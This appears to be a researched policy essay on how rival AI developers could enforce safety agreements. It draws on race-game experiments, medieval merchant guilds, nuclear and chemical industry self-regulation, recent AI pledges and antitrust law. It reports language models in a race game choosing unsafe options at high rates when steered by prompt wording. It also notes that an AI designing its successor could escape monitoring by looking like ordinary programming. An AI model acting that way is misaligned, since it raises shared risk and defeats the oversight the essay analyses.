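A player can win the whole prize from a safe rival with a single unsafe round, which carries only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. A cautious player therefore has almost as much reason to play one unsafe round when the maximum is 90% as when it is 60%. But if both players keep playing unsafe rounds, they end up far worse off than if both had stayed safe.

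Fernández Domingos and Han found in unplanned analyses that participants responded to each other. In one, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. The link was weaker in the type of analysis they had registered, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just been safe, players who were further ahead chose unsafe development less often. But this result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. They also caution that these associations do not show that one move caused the next.

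The experiment differs from an AI race in two important ways. The experimental race ended by chance, so a player could not end it sooner by going faster. Each player also bore only the risk it took itself, whereas an AI catastrophe could destroy a careful developer along with a reckless one. A shared risk would give players another reason to want their rivals to be safe, but their own caution would protect them less.

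### Races between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on the study. In two-player races, the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

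Models with similar averages could follow different rules. GPT-5-nano's choices depended mostly on how far ahead or behind it was, while those of two Gemini models depended mostly on the maximum risk. For people, the rival's last move was the best predictor by a wide margin. This result supports the earlier finding, but it comes from a new analysis of the same data.

The races with more players show no clear effect of group size.

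| Model | Unsafe choices, three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs changed with the number of players. Under Pham and colleagues' formula, when everyone is safe in a round, each player gains 1 point in a two-player race but loses 0.2 points in a five-player race.

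In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably happened because a player that often makes unsafe choices tends to take the lead, not because leading makes it reckless. Since choices can affect position in this way, it is also hard to tell from the human data how being ahead or behind affects people's choices.

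The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Qwen was not among the seven models they compared with people, and larger models may do better. But if a model can't follow the race, its unsafe choices are little evidence of how it would respond to competition.

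Wording had large effects as well. Describing the executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. These models are therefore a poor substitute for human players, let alone for companies, at least until their answers are stable when the same game is worded differently.

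In both studies, players could punish a rival only by speeding up themselves. With three or more players, speeding up also hurts players who chose safely. Players who answered an unsafe move with one of their own might have preferred a sanction that targeted only the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future versions of the game test monitoring, binding commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

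## Have rival traders or firms enforced rules on each other before?

Laboratory games end within hours, but an agreement among companies would have to last for years, so historical cases offer a longer test. Medieval merchants boycotted rulers who robbed them, and a group of Mediterranean traders may have refused to hire agents who had cheated a colleague, though historians still disagree about the merchants. In the United States, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect all their plants, which seems to have worked. Chemical companies adopted a safety code but barely enforced it, and at first it did not work.

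### Merchants who boycotted rulers

A medieval ruler could tax visiting merchants for years, but he could also rob them or let his subjects do so. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds, the associations that supervised a town's traders, made it costly for rulers to break their promises of protection. Greif repeated the argument in "Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State", a chapter of his 2006 book.

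In the model, a city taxes visiting merchants and pays to protect them, but it can save money by leaving some of them unprotected. Trade grows with the number of merchants up to a point. Suppose that *x* merchants produce trade worth *x*(200 − *x*) a year, which peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The city takes 20% of the trade in tax and spends half the tax on protection, so at the peak it keeps 1,000 a year. At a discount factor of 0.8, losing 1 in every future year is equivalent to losing 4 now.

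If the city leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 10. If he never comes back, the other 99 still produce trade worth 9,999, so the city loses only 0.1 a year, or 0.4 in total. His boycott doesn't deter the city, because losing one merchant barely reduces trade when it is at its peak.

Telling his friends may not help the cheated merchant. If three of them also stay away, the city loses 6.4, which is still less than the 10 it saved. Five or six friends would be enough here, but the model has a vast number of tiny merchants, so the city can always cheat so few that losing their friends' trade doesn't matter either.

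A guild that tells every merchant changes the calculation. The city now risks its entire 1,000 a year, worth 4,000, while even cheating everyone saves it only 1,000. If τ is the tax rate and *c* is the cost of protection per unit of trade, the threat of a full boycott works when

*c* ≤ (τ − *c*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

Merchants may not obey a boycott, because anyone who breaks it becomes more valuable to the city. When only 85 merchants are trading, driving one of them away saves the city 11.5 but costs it 12.4, so the city has reason to protect him even without a guild. The city can therefore cheat 15 merchants and make separate deals with the other 85, saving 150 and losing only 90. To prevent this, a guild may need the power to punish members who keep trading, not just the power to announce a boycott.

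### How guilds punished boycott-breakers

Guilds could enforce rules on their members because membership was valuable at home. Members often had a monopoly on retail trade in their town and paid no tolls. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who defied a ban on trading with another town could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the rest, and anyone who ignored his exclusion was fined 5 shillings. The fine penalized second-order free riding, which means failing to help punish those who break the rules.

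The history of German merchants in Bruges shows what happened with and without such penalties. In 1280, they and most of the city's other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg. Bruges signed a new agreement two years later, but kept its promises only to the other groups. The Germans' local office had no power over merchants who stayed in Germany, so Bruges had little to fear from another German boycott.

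In 1284, several German towns boycotted Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of all the German offices abroad. From 1307 to 1309, the Germans alone boycotted Bruges, which gave way and kept the resulting agreement. By the time of another boycott in 1358, the Hansa, a league of German towns, punished disobedience with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne declined, and Bruges settled in 1360.

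This sequence is the best evidence for the theory, because the same city treated the same group better once the group could punish its own members. But much else may have changed in those decades. The boycotts were also poorly targeted. The merchants gave up their own trade, and the boycott of Norway cut off grain and, according to a chronicler, caused a famine.

### Were the guilds really cartels?

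Dessí and Ogilvie argue in *Social Capital and Collusion* that this account is too flattering. They point out that most guilds were local associations with no foreign ruler to restrain. Guilds also made trade less safe by fighting each other over privileges. Most trading centres hosted half a dozen foreign guilds, whose quarrels made a joint boycott unlikely if a ruler cheated only one of them. Guilds everywhere also paid rulers for the right to exclude outsiders from trade. Dessí and Ogilvie conclude that rulers supported guilds because a guild was an efficient way to tax trade, and that rulers and guilds shared monopoly profits at everyone else's expense.

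The first objection does not apply, since the theory concerns only guilds that traded over long distances. The point about joint boycotts is more serious. The boycott of 1280 shows that several groups could act together, but also that a ruler could single out the weakest group afterwards.

Greif asks why powerful rulers would have helped foreign merchants organise if guilds served only to take a larger share for themselves. He also notes that trade expanded after security agreements. Genoa's trade with North Africa, for example, more than doubled after one in 1161. But Genoa and the local ruler were political allies, so the example shows that merchants valued security but doesn't show that guilds provided it.

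Both accounts could be true of the same guild. Greif accepts that the Hansa crushed competing traders once it had made its members safe. Developers that could punish each other for neglecting safety could probably also use that power to keep new developers out.

*Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that the city saves a full 1% of its protection costs by cheating one merchant in a hundred. If the city instead saves only what it costs to protect the trade that this merchant adds, it saves 0.1 and loses 0.4. The merchant's own boycott is then enough to deter cheating, so the guild isn't needed.

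Von der Fehr and Harbord also doubt that guilds had to force members to join a boycott. Merchants boycotted cities that had refused to pay compensation, and once the model includes a demand for compensation, staying away can be in each merchant's own interest. The guild would then only have to spread information and control its membership. That may be right in theory, but the German towns evidently did not rely on self-interest. They posted ships in the Danish straits to stop their own merchants from smuggling food to Norway.

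### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the 11th century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily steal them or lie about the price. Greif has argued since 1989 that an agent who cheated one Maghribi merchant could expect none of the others to hire him. His evidence comes mainly from letters that survived in a synagogue in old Cairo.

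Merchants had a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat even if they had lost nothing to him. An agent stays honest if his job is worth more to him than what he could steal. An agent with a good name can expect to find work again if his job ends for a reason other than cheating. A known cheat can't expect that, so the job is worth less to him at any given wage, and a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

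*Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord, 2006) restates Greif's formula for the lowest wage that keeps an agent honest. Suppose that an agent can steal 100, that *d* is 0.9 and that each job has a 20% chance per year of ending for reasons other than cheating. An honest agent without a job has a 50% chance of finding one immediately and the same chance in each later year, while a known cheat never finds one. Neither earns anything without a job. Merchants would then have to pay the honest agent about 11.6 a year to keep him honest, and would have to pay the cheat 28. If jobs ended only because of cheating, both would need 10, and merchants would have no reason to avoid the cheat.

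Merchants who weren't cheated therefore lose nothing by punishing the agent who cheated, as long as enough honest agents are looking for work. A developer that refuses to work with a rival has far fewer other partners to choose from.

Harbord objects that a cheated merchant has no reason to dismiss his agent if nobody else saw the theft. A new agent would be no more honest, and switching has a cost. The merchant therefore does better to say nothing and keep the agent he has, and agents would foresee this and steal.

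Harbord's solution is for the agent to compensate the victim. The Maghribis shunned an agent only until he did so, which gave the victim a reason to report the cheating. It also meant that the group didn't permanently lose a useful agent over a mistaken accusation. But compensation makes false accusations profitable. Harbord suggests that this is why the Maghribis allowed anyone to cheat a merchant who had been accused of cheating.

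### Did the Maghribis really punish as a group?

The historical evidence is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject the claim that the traders lacked effective courts and had to rely on ostracism. They say none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. They also say the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. But they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally.

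Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends each of his five examples. The clearest concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, whom others accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Greif's critics took a reference to a "court" to mean a court of law, but Greif says that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. Abūn complained in a letter that nobody in the region would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network, which would mean that the punishment continued after he was cleared.

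In another case, a merchant in Egypt appealed to a court several times against Yaḥyā, his agent in Tunisia, without result. He then threatened to tell Jewish communities in east and west what Yaḥyā had done. Yaḥyā complained that people had turned hostile and that those who owed him money were withholding it. Greif sees this as group punishment. But the debtors profited by withholding the money, so they had a reason to believe the accusation whether or not it was true. A Jewish community leader told Yaḥyā that his accuser was known for making false claims.

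The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif agrees that the Maghribis used courts, and says that courts helped to define cheating and make it public, a role like that of the record-keeper in Milgrom and colleagues' model. He adds that his critics' sources mention only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the surviving documents can't show how much traders relied on the law. The same must be true of how much they relied on reputation. Greif's reading of Abūn's case seems sound to a reader without Arabic, but five cases can show only that group punishment sometimes happened, not how reliably it deterred anyone.

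### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another accident would turn the public against all American reactor operators, and under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, they would have to help pay for it. The operators set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to.

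The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced plant staff to inspect and rate every American nuclear plant, and shows the ratings to the chief executives of the other operators. Membership is formally voluntary, but the blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the industry's official regulator, writes that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

This is close to pool punishment, because operators pay for enforcement in advance and no single operator has to confront another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that by 2000 INPO had twice shown its assessment of a member to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission then carried out its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. So few disclosures in about 20 years could mean that the threat worked or that INPO was reluctant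 to use it.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* credits self-regulation with transforming nuclear safety. As the title suggests, plant operators had a reason to police each other because each one's future depended on how the others ran their plants. But the industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), inspected every plant. With no uninspected plants for comparison, its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed after the Three Mile Island accident.

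A private inspector may also give the official one an excuse to do less. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by an American watchdog group, quotes an NRC chief who complained in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the commission withdrew, INPO would lose the most serious threat it can make against its members.

### Chemical companies that inspected themselves

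The chemical industry had a similar shock in 1984, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most Americans didn't distinguish between companies, so the reputations of careful companies suffered along with those of careless ones. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a new programme, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

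Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so, partly because antitrust law often limits how competitors may punish each other. Instead, it embarrassed companies that were slow to adopt the codes at meetings of chief executives.

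King and Lenox tested whether embarrassment was enough to make members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduce their emissions. The program grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They used emissions reports that American factories had to file with the government from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

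Members polluted more than comparable companies even before they joined. If membership protected a company's reputation and nobody checked its performance, the worst polluters had the most to gain from joining, which would explain this. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members.

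The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this test can measure the effect of membership only in companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the programme's failure to speed up members' reductions does not mean that they made none.

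The industry later tightened the rules. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports an industry representative's reply to the research, which was that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later described compliance and auditing as mandatory. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme.

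Outside checks should make it harder for a company to join and do nothing. But showing that they made emissions fall faster would require a new comparison of members with non-members, because King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before the checks began.

### Which of these conditions do AI developers share?

| Case | Who found out about a breach | What a rule-breaker could lose | What punishing cost the others |
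|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant guilds | Guild officials | Trading rights at home | Their own trade during a boycott |
| Maghribi traders | Other merchants, by letter | Future work | Little, if other agents were available |
| Nuclear operators | Inspectors the industry paid for | Insurance, and possibly the right to operate | A share of the inspectors' budget |
| Chemical companies before outside checks | Often only the company itself | Standing among other chief executives | Almost nothing |

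The cost of punishing rule-breakers does not explain which of these schemes succeeded. Merchants accepted heavy losses during boycotts, while chemical companies never expelled a polluter, though doing so would have cost them little. The chemical programme lacked both an independent way to identify rule-breakers and a penalty that mattered to them. King and Lenox conclude that industries may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but don't compete with it.

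Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, they understand each other's technology, and an accident at one would harm the rest. A shared inspection body would therefore be a more promising model than a list of good practices with each developer judging its own compliance. King also thinks an effective programme needs a threat from government or campaign groups, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

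AI developers differ from nuclear operators mainly in how much they compete. King and Lenox point out that regulation reduced economic competition among nuclear operators. An operator that had to shut a plant for repairs lost money, but an AI developer that has to stop for a month could also fall behind its rivals for good. It therefore has more reason to hide problems from inspectors, and its rivals have more reason to exaggerate them. Nuclear inspectors also visit plants that are already running, while an AI inspector would have to judge unreleased systems that change from week to week.

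In the successful cases, the rule-breaker also depended on something that others controlled. A merchant from Bremen needed the German offices abroad, and a nuclear operator needs insurance and a licence. A leading AI developer may need nothing comparable from its rivals. The penalty would then have to come from an insurer, a customer or a government.

These industries organised only after something had gone badly wrong. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government considers dangerous, untrustworthy or out of control. AI developers will probably find it easier to agree if they wait for an accident like Three Mile Island, but the damage from an AI accident might not be confined to one site.

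## What enforcement do AI developers' agreements contain, and what could be added?

By December 2026, the leading AI developers had made several public promises about safety, but had announced no penalty for breaking them. Insurers, customers and governments could penalize a developer that breaks its promises, and American antitrust law gives them more freedom to do so than it gives the developers. These outsiders would first have to learn of a breach, which is hard while developers keep their most capable models in-house.

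### What developers have promised so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. Its members later agreed to tell each other about threats and weaknesses they discover. The forum has announced no penalty for a member that withholds a discovery, and the other members might never know that it did.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own limits and largely judged for itself whether it had kept to them.

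Several developers have safety policies of this kind, with firm commitments to hold a model back if it lacks the required safeguards. But *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that Anthropic allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passes the same danger level without them. Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Such conditions are understandable, since a company that pauses alone may achieve little. But if every developer sets them, a single developer that races ahead can release all the others from their commitments.

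In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers, including Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow automated AI research if necessary. The statement commits nobody to slow down, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that the signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

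Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction on the same day, but neither reply Berkowitz quotes contains a specific promise. All four companies therefore supported a slower pace, but none accepted a limit on its pace that another company could enforce.

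### The planned standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027.

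The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself or only write the standards, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (2026).

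The model for the new body is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion is a severe penalty because federal law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to be members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and can review its decisions. An AI developer that left the new body could carry on as before unless the government made membership a condition of doing business.

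The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. There may be another chance, as *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the new federal AI task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation.

### The White House Accord

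On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. It describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the auditor's reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the agreement isn't legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision, though Trump called it "morally binding".

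The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) objects that the leading developers already had all four layers and that the Accord set no deadlines. The second objection is now out of date because the companies agreed on 3 December to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each also aims to have a board committee review its compliance by that January date. These deadlines make it easier to tell when a company has fallen behind, but it is still unclear how anyone would respond.

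| Promise | Who is bound | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | The members | None announced |
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Mostly each company itself | None |
| Anthropic's revised pledge to pause | Anthropic | Anthropic | None in the pledge |
| Employees' statement | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | None announced |
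| Planned standards authority | Companies that join | Auditors it certifies | Undecided |
| White House Accord | Six companies | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

The Accord's auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board. This may help directors restrain their managers, but it does much less to help a rival find out whether it is the only company complying.

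### Which sanctions would hit only the rule-breaker?

Every sanction in the table below can target a single developer. They differ in how much they burden the enforcer and in whether they make an accident more likely.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Main cost to the enforcer | Effect on the shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding incident reports or unpublished research | Other developers | The rule-breaker may stop sharing too | Raises it |
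| Exclusion from joint testing | Other developers | Losing the rule-breaker's results | Raises it if models go untested |
| Publishing the breach | Embedded evaluators | Losing access or future work | Little, if attackers learn nothing useful |
| Refusing insurance or charging more | Insurers | Lost premiums | Little |
| Refusing to buy | Customers | A worse or dearer product | Probably lowers it |
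| Refusing computing power | Cloud providers | Losing a large customer | Lowers it if no other provider steps in |
| Refusing money | Investors | Missed profits | Could raise it if the developer cuts safety first |
| Fining a developer or blocking a release | Governments | Inspectors and court cases | Blocking lowers it; fines may not |

### Withholding safety information

Incident reports are the easiest thing for developers to withhold, but withholding them can hurt the developers that kept the agreement. Suppose A breaks the agreement, and B responds by withholding a report that would have lowered A's chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If the accident would cause losses of 300 for A and 200 each for B and C, withholding the report adds an expected loss of 3 for A and 2 each for B and C. C may have had no say in the decision, and these figures leave out the harm to the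 public.

Developers should probably keep sharing urgent warnings even with a rival that has broken the rules. It is better to withhold unpublished research that mainly saves the rival time. Published research can't be withheld as a sanction, because everyone can read it.

Joint testing has the same problem as incident reports, since a rule-breaker excluded from it may release a model that nobody else has examined. The other developers could instead test the model but refuse to certify it. The rule-breaker would still learn about its model's dangers but would lose a certificate that customers or insurers might want. This works only if somebody outside the group cares about the certificate.

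Any developer can avoid the trouble of imposing these sanctions by leaving them to the others. If B stops sharing with A but C continues, A may even reward C by sharing A's own reports.

### Letting evaluators publish

An embedded evaluator could publicly report a breach with little burden on rival developers. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that companies keep their commitments, report incidents, and examine how models are trained as well as the finished models. That would make them a good source of evidence, but they couldn't threaten to expose a breach if they needed the company's permission to publish.

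An evaluator may also stay quiet to keep its access, especially if it hopes that another evaluator or a journalist will expose the breach first. Developers could reduce this temptation by paying evaluators from a common fund, fixing the length of their contracts and agreeing in advance to publish any confirmed breach. If a company ended an evaluator's access early, the evaluator should be free to announce it.

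Publicity alone may be a weak penalty. The chemical industry's safety programme relied on embarrassing companies in front of other chief executives, and its members cut emissions no faster than other companies. Evaluators' findings would matter more if they led to a lost contract or an official investigation.

However, an official investigation could make companies more reluctant to show evaluators anything damaging. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, is investigating several AI developers and plans to compel testimony from METR.

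### Insurers, customers and suppliers

An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Unlike a rival developer, an insurer has a financial reason to judge risk correctly, since it loses money if it charges too little. But another insurer may offer easier terms, and a rich developer may go without insurance, which American nuclear operators cannot easily do. A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance would make the threat of higher premiums or refused cover much stronger, although no insurer could fully cover the worst catastrophes.

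Customers could refuse to buy from a developer that breaks its promises. But most will probably leave the boycott to others, because each customer gains from having the best model and gets almost none of the safety benefit of its own boycott. A government buys enough to influence a developer on its own. Mengesha suggests making access to government contracts and publicly funded computing power depend on how well a company has planned its response to emergencies.

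Cutting off computing power would be the most drastic commercial penalty. It would stop a developer that rents most of its computers, but do little to one with its own data centres. Cloud providers have conflicting interests. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and sold it computing power while competing with it. If Google cut Anthropic off, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was enforcing an agreement or getting rid of a rival. A provider that doesn't compete with AI developers would be more impartial, but would lose a large customer, perhaps to a less scrupulous provider.

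Investors could write safety conditions into their contracts before investing. Afterward, they have less reason to act, because a penalty lowers the value of their own shares. An investor with a stake in only one developer also wants that developer to beat its competitors. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy has more to lose from an AI disaster, but its stake in any one developer may be too small to influence that developer.

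### Money that developers put up in advance

Each developer could leave a deposit with an outside body, which would keep it if the developer broke the rules. This would avoid the question of who bears the burden of punishing violators. Mengesha proposes a version in which companies would list in a public registry which events would make them act and what they would do, and would forfeit a bond or an insurance instrument if they failed to follow through.

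A bond costs an honest developer only what it could have earned on the money elsewhere. At 5% a year, a $1 billion bond costs about $50 million a year, while a detected breach costs the full $1 billion. If the holder catches half of all breaches, the bond deters those worth less than about $500 million to the developer. Winning the race could be worth far more, so a bond is better suited to preventing skipped tests and late incident reports than a final sprint to win.

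A forfeited bond should not go to the other developers, or they would profit from accusing each other. The money could compensate victims or pay for inspections. Larger developers should post larger bonds, because an amount that a leading company could easily afford could keep a small one out of the market.

### Penalties from governments

A government can fine a developer or stop it from releasing a model, and the government doesn't fall behind in the race by doing so. It can also bind developers that never signed an agreement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei argued in June that testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control should be mandatory.

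California already has a law of this kind, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that ignores its own published framework therefore breaks the law. The fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and each company writes its own framework. But the law shows how a government can penalize companies for breaking a voluntary promise without dictating what they promise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

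Governments can leave enforcement to each other too. All countries benefit if somebody else makes AI safer, and a country that penalises its developers may worry about losing them to one that doesn't.

### What enforcers have to be able to see

Amodei describes pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe, but two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a company had done so. An enforceable promise has to be more definite. The law firm Holland & Knight describes one possible version, in which a developer whose model shows a certain ability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, has to pass specific safety checks before going further.

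The law firm also lists three things Amodei suggests developers could limit: the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Computing power is probably the easiest to check, because it leaves records of chips, electricity and cloud bills. The use of AI to improve AI may be the hardest, because an AI system designing its successor could look from outside like one doing ordinary programming.

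Monitoring has to cover more than released models, because a developer could use its best model in-house to build the next one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers that would avoid racing if they could see each other's progress may race if they learn of it too late.

Evaluators could shorten the delay without giving away trade secrets by reporting only whether a developer is within the agreed limits. Rivals would also learn less about each other's plans from a yes or no than from a description of the model, which may reduce antitrust risk. But the other developers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, because they couldn't check it.

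An enforcer needs time to notice a breach, confirm it and impose the penalty, and the rule-breaker keeps developing AI throughout. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how quickly a country could catch up by secretly breaking a two-country pause if its rival starts six months ahead. It would need 12 months if it resumed development at the start of the pause, but only about 5.7 months if it resumed two years later, because both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause.

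As that window shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens when the window falls below about 6.9 months.

| Gan's assumption | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
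| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't hold even at the start |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the model is about countries. It probably understates how hard it is to sustain an agreement between rival companies, which are often closer in capability. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Between equally capable countries, an agreement holds only if a country that cheated would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to win. A pause may therefore need more inspection as it goes on, even if everyone has complied.

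### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those whose only purpose is to limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

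Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it lawful. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society had defended the ban partly by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. An agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would look very different to a court.

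Punishing a rule-breaker creates a second problem, because a joint refusal to deal with a company is a boycott, which can violate antitrust law. In 1990, the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees, even though many people thought they deserved more. The court had been more lenient in 1985 towards a cooperative of office-supply retailers that expelled a member. It said expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that companies needed to compete.

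Under that test, expulsion is much riskier legally if the developer can't compete without the group. But expulsion that does a developer little harm won't deter a breach. Penalties carry less legal risk when a government imposes them or when insurers, customers or evaluators each decide on them independently.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must apply the rule of reason to it, and companies that notify the government of a joint project generally face only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose. But the protection does not generally extend to restrictions on the research that each member does separately, such as those a pacing agreement would impose.

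### Do developers need a waiver?

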